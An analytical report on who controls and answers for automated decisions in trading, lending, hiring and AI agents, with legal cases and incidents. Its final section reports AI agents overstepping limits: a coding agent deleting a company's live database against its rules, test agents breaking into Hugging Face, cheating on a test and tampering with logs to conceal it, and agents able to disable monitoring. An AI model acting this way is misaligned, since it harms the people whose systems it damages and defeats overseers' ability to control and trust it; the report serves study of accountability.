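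Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which learning programs made trading worse for everyone else, but less visibly than in the flash crash. In each round, two programs received the true value of an asset and decided how much to trade. A third program set the price using the total volume of orders, which included random orders from uninformed traders.

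To illustrate what the two programs stood to gain, suppose a share is worth £12 more than the market expects, and every 1,000 shares the programs buy push the price up by £1.

| Program A buys | Program B buys | Rise in price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | £8 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | £6 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | £7 | £20,000 | £15,000 |

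The top row shows ordinary competition, in which neither program could gain by changing only its own order. The middle row shows what a cartel would choose. Both programs earn 12.5 per cent more than in the top row, but each could earn even more by cheating, as A does in the bottom row. Human cartels usually try to prevent cheating by making agreements and threatening to punish those who break them.

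The programs in the simulation could do neither. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimates, called Q-values, of how profitable each of 15 order sizes would be in each situation. After every round it corrected one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. Dou and colleagues set them at 0.01 and 0.95. If the old estimate was 100 and the latest round gave 120, the new estimate would be 100.2. Each program usually picked the order size with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less and less often over time. It distinguished situations only by the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price.

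They ran 1,000 separate sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. When there was little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10 per cent higher than under competition, which is close to three-quarters of the cartel's gain in the table.

The programs had in effect learned to punish each other. Dou and colleagues tested this by disturbing the price. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after a larger one, which looked like cheating, both traded aggressively for about two rounds before returning to smaller orders. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the collusion score fell to zero.

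With a lot of random trading, prices became too noisy to reveal cheating, but the programs still made more than competitive profits. Sometimes a large order lost heavily through bad luck. The program then stopped placing orders of that size, so its estimate stayed too low. It repeated lucky orders, which corrected estimates that were too high. As a result, both programs traded too cautiously, which happened to raise both programs' profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". In both kinds of market, prices became less accurate and other traders found it harder to trade without moving them.

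*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and these programs had none. This is a fair point about language, and it is also why the law has trouble with the result. American antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so according to Dou and colleagues, this behaviour is largely outside its reach. Each firm would still answer for its own orders, but each order could be small, honestly priced and within every risk limit, so perhaps nobody would answer for the joint result.

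In the quieter market, the designers could still have changed the outcome by leaving the previous price out of both programs' memories. But neither firm would have a commercial reason to do so, and an engineer who inspected only one of the programs might see just a program that traded cautiously and profitably. The designers therefore have control without answerability, though their control is weak because it depends on firms knowing about an effect that none of them set out to create.

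The simulation is better evidence that such behaviour is possible than that it is common. The two programs learned by playing against each other for between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, under rules that never changed. The number of rounds may not be much of an obstacle in practice, because hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets before using them. It is less certain that programs trained separately by different firms would also collude. Collusion also weakened as Dou and colleagues added more traders.

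### How far AI agents trade on their own

Software has traded for decades without anyone approving each order, but software that works out its own strategy is newer. Dou and colleagues report that, as of mid-2025, the SEC had approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, large digital platforms had begun to offer bots that learn, and leading hedge funds were adopting AI. Some of these uses are narrow. Nasdaq's system, for example, adjusts how long certain orders wait before they can trade, and investors still decide what to buy.

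General-purpose AI agents have also traded with real money. In October 2025, a start-up called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, and no person approved the trades. When the contest ended about two and a half weeks later, two models had made money and four had lost it. People had still chosen the market, the stake and the instructions, and the $60,000 total is trivial for a trading firm.

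It is hard to establish how common such trading is in late 2026, because firms guard their strategies and exchanges receive orders without learning what produced them. The strongest evidence is for learning software that does limited jobs within a firm's risk controls and for small accounts that agents run themselves, but it does not show that agents independently run a large part of the market. Even a small account can be difficult to supervise. A hobbyist who gives an agent a brokerage password may set no limit except the balance, and the broker's safeguards under the market access rule protect mainly against erroneous or oversized orders, not against a foolish strategy.

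### Control at each point

People have the widest control over a trade when they design the system, but the law makes them answer for it unevenly. Knight answered for careless deployment, B2C2 profited from a design choice whose consequences its programmer hadn't foreseen, and the designers of two programs that learned to collude might never have to explain themselves. The designers of a learning system choose what the program can observe, what counts as success and which tests it must pass, but not each response. Building the system is therefore weaker evidence that they controlled a particular trade than it was for Boonen.

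Answerability matches control most closely for settings and limits. A broker can set limits that block orders automatically, at the speed of the market, and the SEC can penalise the broker for failing to set them. But a firm's limits apply only to its own orders. They would not have stopped the flash crash on their own, and two colluding programs that place small orders would easily stay within them. If anyone controls the combined results of different firms' trading, it has to be exchanges and regulators.

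Usually no human decides an automated trade at the moment it is made. Staff may be able to halt the system, and a firm that gives them clear alerts and permission to disconnect it keeps some real control. But Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene and made things worse. When a trading firm answers for a single order, we can normally infer at most that someone there could have built or limited the system differently.

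## Who decides an algorithmic loan application, and who answers for it?

A loan application takes longer than a trade and involves more parties. For the woman who scored 611, a credit bureau supplied her financial history, a vendor built the model, the bank set the cut-off at 620, and an officer clicked to confirm the result. Suppose also that the bureau's file on her included someone else's missed phone bill, which lowered her score by 15 points.

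| Party | Change that would have got her the loan | What it knew about her case |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Removing the wrong entry, for a score of 626 | The entry, but not that it was wrong |
| Vendor | Giving missed phone bills less weight | Nothing |
| Bank | Lowering the cut-off to 610 | Nothing at the time it chose the cut-off |
| Loan officer | Overriding the refusal | A score and the word "decline" |

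Any of the four could have reversed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But none of them knew about the mistake, so none could have made an informed choice to correct it. The woman is the most likely person to notice it, if somebody tells her what the bank relied on. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate an entry the applicant disputes.

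Often no loan officer decides the application. Upstart, an American company, supplies lending models to more than 100 banks and credit unions. According to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, 91 per cent of the loans it enabled in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated. But Upstart describes such loans as involving no human intervention "by Upstart", so the lenders' own staff may have been involved. The figure also excludes applications that the models turned down.

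The models can also tighten or loosen lending. Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart's Q3 earnings call* quotes the chief executive, David Girouard, explaining that the models had responded to economic signals by reducing approvals and raising interest rates. At a traditional bank, a credit committee might have made that decision, but Upstart's staff had built models that could make it for them. The staff could presumably have overruled the models, so they kept control over the system's design and limits but gave up the choice of when to tighten lending.

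### What a lender must tell a refused applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, however complicated the lender's model is. A lender that tells an applicant only that their score was too low does not satisfy Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, applied this duty to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it warned lenders that failing to understand their own models would be no defence. In September 2023 it added that lenders who copy the sample form of common reasons, as many do, could not tick the nearest box if the real reason was missing. A phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague for a customer whose credit limit the lender had cut because of how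 she spent her money.

Circulars only interpret the law; the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation's provisions on unintentional discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but did not address the duty to give reasons.

The duty is less demanding than it first appears, though. The official commentary on Regulation B does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough. Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant with people who only just passed, and it accepts comparing her with all applicants. Suppose the woman's 611 points came from three factors:

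| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 140 | 150 | 190 |
| Card balances | 250 | 270 | 265 |
| Recent applications for credit | 221 | 202 | 215 |
| Total | 611 | 622 | 670 |

The rejected applicant fell furthest short on her card balances (by 20 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on her credit history (by 50 points) when compared with all applicants. A rejection letter citing either reason would be accurate, but the first might lead her to pay off her card and the second to wait a few years.

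A simple scorecard adds up the points for each factor, but factors in a learned model often interact. Imagine that a short credit history alone lowers an applicant's score by 10 points and high card balances alone lower it by 20, but the two together lower it by 60. Many analysts would divide the 60 points between the factors using Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Short history takes off 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, an average of 25. High balances take off 20 or 50, an average of 35. The letter would list both factors, but the applicant would not learn that half of the 60 points came from the combination. In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB pointed out that such explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to check them.

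### Where the reasons come from

A lender may refuse a loan application without anyone there knowing why, though a person reading the refusal letter naturally assumes that somebody does. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement with the student lender Earnest, gives good grounds for doubting that assumption. It sets out the office's allegations, which Earnest denies.

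Earnest employees who refused an application had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest later introduced a model that generated reasons automatically, but sometimes it produced none. The file then went to an employee, who had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, "without insight" into what the model had done.

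If the allegations are right, Earnest sent out reasons for its decisions for years without reliably knowing what the reasons were. The duty to give reasons gave the attorney general something to enforce, and it gives every lender a motive to understand its model, but a letter listing reasons is poor evidence that anyone understands the model. The settlement requires better evidence from Earnest, which must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and must be able to verify each reason on every notice.

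Reasons give the applicant some control if they are true. The woman with the wrong phone bill can dispute it, and someone with high card balances can pay them down and apply again. But the reasons come too late to affect the application that failed, so they can only help with the next one.

### When staff override the model

Earnest's underwriters had a great deal of control when a loan was decided. The company's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, underwriters could override both refusals and prices until 2018. An applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example, might get a better rate than the model had offered. No written policy governed these overrides, staff had no set way to record them, and some applicants in similar financial positions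 got different results.

The attorney general treated the underwriters' freedom to change decisions as part of the problem. An underwriter who can change a decision can do so arbitrarily, and an applicant may understand an underwriter's unfavorable decision no better than a model's.

The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, wholly or partly to reproduce underwriters' decisions from its refinancing business. A student whom the new model refused might therefore have been affected by judgements that underwriters had made about other people years earlier. Those underwriters would have influenced the outcome of her application without controlling it.

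Experiments give a more favourable picture of human discretion. In *Machine + man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a company whose AI software helps businesses decide how much credit to give their customers. They gave a random group of lenders a slider for adjusting the model's output and found that this discretion could improve on the model alone. These lenders dealt with business customers, about whom they might know things the model did not, whereas an officer who sees only a consumer's score has much less to add.

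In another randomised trial, described in *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar gave credit scores to the loan committees of a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. The committees became more productive and made more decisions themselves instead of referring them to their managers. They also put in more effort when they only expected to receive a score later, perhaps because the bank could use it to check their work.

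Even loan officers with no power to override a score may be able to steer the result. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a bank that based its decisions entirely on a score and rewarded officers for the volume they lent. It reports that officers often re-entered an applicant's details until a failing score passed, and that loans with more attempts were more likely to default. The officers had no formal say in the decision but controlled the inputs, and a record of only the final scores and decisions would have shown them following the model every time.

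### Unintended discrimination

ECOA forbids lenders from refusing someone credit because of race or sex. Until recently, federal regulators also used it against disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that treats everyone alike puts one group at a significant disadvantage without sufficient justification. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, which matters for AI lending because a model can learn to disadvantage a group without any person intending it.

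The office alleged that until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave weight to the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college fail to repay their loans. A reliable borrower could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted, and the office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalized this way.

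The Department of Education supplied the default rate but had no say over how a private lender used it. Earnest's staff chose the variable and its weight, so they had control at the design stage. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that they never tested the models for disparate impact. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). It also agreed to test its models every year and to stop using the default rate. Answerability matched control here, but the settlement came almost eight years after Earnest had dropped the variable from that model.

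By then, federal policy was moving the other way. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include disparate-impact liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB proposed a matching change to Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In April 2026 it adopted the change as proposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that in ECOA's nearly 50 years, the regulator had never before taken the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

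The CFPB says this clarifies what the statute requires. The National Consumer Law Center takes the opposite view in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, thinks it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. States can still act under their own laws, and Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* treats the Earnest settlement as an example of states stepping in while federal enforcement shrinks.

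Under the new rule, a lender can still test its model, find that one variable accounts for most of a racial gap, and replace that variable. But if nobody intended the gap, the federal regulator will no longer use ECOA to make the lender answer for failing to look for it. The rule therefore removes the lender's answerability to that regulator for unintended gaps without changing anyone's control over them.

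The Apple Card case shows that a penalty can be misleading evidence about an algorithm. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, not Apple, made the lending decisions. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

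In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay at least $19.8 million in redress and a $45 million penalty, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty, over matters other than the credit limits. It found that Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of customers' disputes about transactions, that Goldman had mishandled many of those it did receive, and that both had misled customers about interest-free purchases. Both companies answered for what they had controlled, but a reader who knew only about the complaint about credit limits and the $89.8 million total would draw the wrong conclusion about who was at fault for the limits.

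### A credit score as a decision

A dispute over who decides a loan application reached the European Union's highest court. A German bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the credit bureau SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

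The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. Verfassungsblog (2023) distinguishes three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that being refused credit was a significant enough effect. The question was whether a score was itself a decision or only preparation for the bank's decision.

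In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. They relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the applicant "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* also highlights. This test comes close to measuring the bank's causal share, because the bank adds very little if anyone who saw a low score could predict the refusal.

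The court therefore moved answerability towards the party with the real influence, and its test depends on what lenders do, not on who signs the letter. But influence was only part of its reasoning. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that counting only the bank's act would leave a gap in legal protection. The bank could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have had to. As in the Munich ruling on Google, the judges wanted someone to be able to provide a remedy.

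The test also makes SCHUFA answer for something that its customers control. One bank might refuse everyone below a certain score, while another uses the same score as one consideration among ten. The score would be a decision at the first bank but perhaps not at the second. After the ruling, SCHUFA maintained that most of its customers found its scores important but did not usually decide on them alone. Lenders also choose the cut-off that determines whether a score is good enough. The woman in the loan example, with a score of 611, fails at one bank and passes at another, so the bank still influences the outcome even though SCHUFA does too.

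According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges sent OQ's case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

### What counts as an explanation in Europe

The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how the check had produced that result.

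The judges decided she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula, which she could not understand, nor a vague summary would be enough. They suggested that the company might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

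An applicant can do more with that than with an American notice, because she learns what would have changed the outcome ("two more years would have raised you to 620") and not just which factor hurt her ("length of credit history"). A company can produce such an explanation without understanding its model, by changing one entry at a time, rerunning the model and noting when the answer changes. An engineer could automate this in an afternoon. The explanation would be true and useful, but people at the company might never have considered it.

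It would also cover only how changes in the applicant's own details would have affected the result. Nobody has to tell her about the choices other people controlled, such as that she would have passed if the bank had set its cut-off at 610 or if the vendor had given less weight to phone bills.

The EU's AI Act is meant to cover these earlier choices. It classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and design systems that people can oversee. Lenders will have to assign the oversight to competent staff and, before using a system, assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force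 today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for the group of systems that includes credit scoring as 2 December 2027. Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on data protection, discrimination and consumer credit law.

### A vendor that may count as the employer

American judges are considering a similar question about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

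*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, let Mobley's main claims against Workday proceed. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its "agent". Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software carry out that function. A spreadsheet vendor is not an agent if an employer uses its program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true at that stage, so the order does not establish that Workday's software rejected anyone.

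During the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who buy it don't know that it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without the agency theory, it seemed nobody would be liable for it, although the vendor knew about the screening and controlled it. Closing this gap between control and answerability was one of her reasons for reading the statutes as she did.

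Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had itself discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had not alleged facts to support it. The surviving claims were for disparate impact. If employment law followed the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, the federal case against Workday could have ended in 2024, regardless of what its software did.

Another ruling, in June 2026, strengthened the case against the vendor. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday had argued that its liability under California law must depend on that of its customers. Lin disagreed. If the claims succeed, Workday will be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants.

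The case is still undecided. Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for people with age claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class-action status for the wider claims. Workday says those wider claims could cover millions of applicants. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, arguing that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on and that the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

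Workday also points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that had not. If the results really were the same, the features may have made little difference, and Workday had less influence than its customers' reliance would suggest. But reports from people who joined a lawsuit because employers kept turning them down cannot settle this. A better test would compare the rejection rates of all similar applicants with the features on and off.

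A borrower might be able to sue a model vendor without the agency theory. Regulation B defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose software decides who gets a loan arguably fits that definition, while one that only supplies a calculator does not. Cases like SCHUFA's, in which the vendor supplies a score and the lender decides how much weight to give it, would be harder.

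### Who had control and who answered

| Party | What it controlled | How it has had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The accuracy of the record | US bureaus must investigate disputes; no duty for the Department of Education over Earnest's use of its figures |
| Scorer or vendor | The factors and their weights | SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet under the GDPR; Workday so far only as a defendant |
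| Lender | The choice of model, the cut-off and the checks | Earnest through a settlement; US lenders generally through the duty to give reasons |
| Loan officer | The single case, if allowed to override | Rarely in person; Earnest answered for its underwriters' choices |

The lender is the easiest party to call to account, and usually deserves to be, because it can change the model, the cut-off and the amount of testing. But its answerability is much weaker evidence that anyone controlled a particular refusal. At Earnest, underwriters often did control refusals, and the attorney general objected to how they used that control. At a lender that relies on a fully automated model, perhaps nobody looks at the file until the applicant complains. For the woman with someone else's phone bill on her record, that complaint may be the first informed choice anyone makes about her application.

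## Who controls an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and who answers for it?

People decided in advance what kind of action a lending model or Knight Capital's order router could take, even if the output sometimes surprised them. The lending model can give an applicant the wrong score, but it can only give scores, and the router could only send orders, even when it sent millions that nobody wanted. But an AI agent gets a goal and some tools and chooses its own intermediate steps, so the person who set the goal may never have considered the step that does the harm.

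Suppose a manager asks an agent to book her a room at a hotel in Leeds, and the hotel is full. An ordinary booking program would report that there were no rooms. An agent that can read her e-mail and use the company's account might find a colleague's reservation, cancel it, and take the room. The manager didn't forbid this because it never occurred to her. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious; it may simply pursue its goal by methods that nobody authorised.

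The manager's company can limit the agent by instruction or by access. An instruction such as "Don't change other people's bookings" works only if the agent follows it. If the agent's login gives access only to the manager's own bookings, the colleague's room is safe whatever the agent does.

### A refund that Air Canada didn't offer

An early ruling on the subject concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and, when Air Canada refused the refund, took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles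 small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

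Air Canada could have prevented the error by checking the chatbot's answers against its own policy. But it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so we can't tell from the ruling whether an employee wrote the reply or software composed it. The tribunal didn't need to know this to reach its finding, which is good evidence that the airline could have had a more accurate chatbot but no evidence that anyone there chose what the chatbot told Moffatt.

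### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent with enough access can do damage without anyone relying on its words. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which programmers use to test changes away from the live system. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it. In an unrelated file, it found a token, a kind of password for software, that worked on PocketOS's cloud account. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, and the backups were lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds and didn't require human confirmation.

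PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent afterwards listed the ones it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can generate a plausible explanation of almost anything. Brinsa thinks the agent's access matters more. The agent broke its instructions without exceeding that access.

At least four companies could have changed the outcome. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. The cloud provider could have required a second step before a deletion, Cursor could have built one into its software, and Anthropic could perhaps have trained a model that followed the rules more reliably. None of them could realistically have intervened during the nine seconds.

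PocketOS, both the deployer and the victim, bore the loss first. Brinsa reports no lawsuit or penalty. A company that destroys its own data usually has no one to answer to, although its customers might have a claim under their contracts. PocketOS's customers would probably bring any such claim against PocketOS, since they had no contract with the other three.

### Tests that reached real companies

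In the summer of 2026, AI models that developers were still testing broke into other organisations' computers. The largest known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. According to Tech Policy Press (2026), OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test.

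Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described the scale of the Hugging Face compromise to a Senate subcommittee. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents were cheating on a test. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were seeking the answers and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to hide what they had done, including by interfering with logs.

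The attack lasted about two and a half days, which was long enough for a person to stop it, unlike the nine seconds at PocketOS. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff could have ended the test but didn't know they needed to. They could have found out sooner. OpenAI accepted in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

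Knight's staff had also missed warnings, but Knight's router did not conceal its orders. An agent that interferes with logs undermines human control, because people need to know what an agent is doing to control it. Boone (2026) mentions in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI later discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

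Anthropic's cases began with a simpler mistake, a misconfigured test environment. After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's live systems. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the misconfiguration had connected the environment, which an outside partner called Irregular ran, to the open internet.

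In one sense, Claude was therefore following its instructions, since Anthropic had told it to break into something. But in a later assessment, which also covered a fourth case, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they encountered were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The assessment found no attempt at concealment. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that finding, and it has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

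Fault for the misconfiguration is harder to divide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in the partner's environment, while TechSpot quotes the company calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". Either company could have checked the connection. Separately, that August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it controlled a limit that Anthropic would normally set.

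| Event | Who could have changed the design | Who could have changed the settings and limits | Who could have stopped it at the time | Who has answered in law | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Air Canada and any supplier | Air Canada | Nobody saw the reply before Moffatt did | Air Canada | Air Canada, about C$812 |
| PocketOS | Anthropic and Cursor | PocketOS and its cloud provider | Nobody, in practice | No known proceedings | PocketOS bore its own loss |
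| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, if they had known | OpenAI, as a defendant and under investigation | No court has ordered payment; Hugging Face had to investigate the attack |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic and Irregular | Staff at either company, if they had known | Anthropic, under investigation | No known payment |

### Is an agent just a tool?

Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compared AI agents to tools at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He argued that nobody treats a tool as the problem when it carries out an order. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson thinks talking about agents as if they were human helps shield companies from liability for outcomes the companies caused. According to Brinsa, he added that when AI companies have claimed that a system escaped human control, audit trails have later shown that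 it was doing what someone had told it to do.

This is a warning about enforcement that no court has adopted, and it is narrower than it sounds. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law, not merely because customers could misuse it. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Brinsa infers that Ferguson looks for direction, knowledge, control and conduct, and would not hold a developer liable for everything its model made possible.

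Ferguson is right that an agent gets its power from people. Someone chose the model, issued the credentials and decided which safeguards to switch off. If a company could excuse itself by saying "the agent went rogue", it would gain from supervising its agents badly. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost.

His factual claim about audit trails holds up less well. It fits Anthropic's cases fairly closely, because the models were told to break into a computer and broke into the wrong one. But at PocketOS, the agent did what its rules prohibited. OpenAI had told its agents to complete a hacking test, and without being told to, they also attacked Hugging Face and hid the evidence, which a simple tool such as a hammer can't do.

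A company can therefore reply that it controlled the permissions and safeguards but not the particular act. In Anthropic's case, TechSpot reports that the three original incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that the company reviewed. If each run carried that risk independently, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one intrusion, and a batch of 100,000 about a 99 per cent chance. Real runs aren't independent, because one misconfiguration can affect many of them. Still, a company with such figures could predict that a large enough batch would probably cause an intrusion, and could make one less likely, without knowing which run would cause it or whose computers it would enter.

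The reply is correct as a description, but it doesn't excuse much. A farmer who leaves a gate open may have to pay for the damage his cattle do, even though he didn't choose the field or the crops they trampled. He could have prevented the damage by shutting the gate, without knowing where they would go. Similarly, a test environment with no working route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face and every other possible target.

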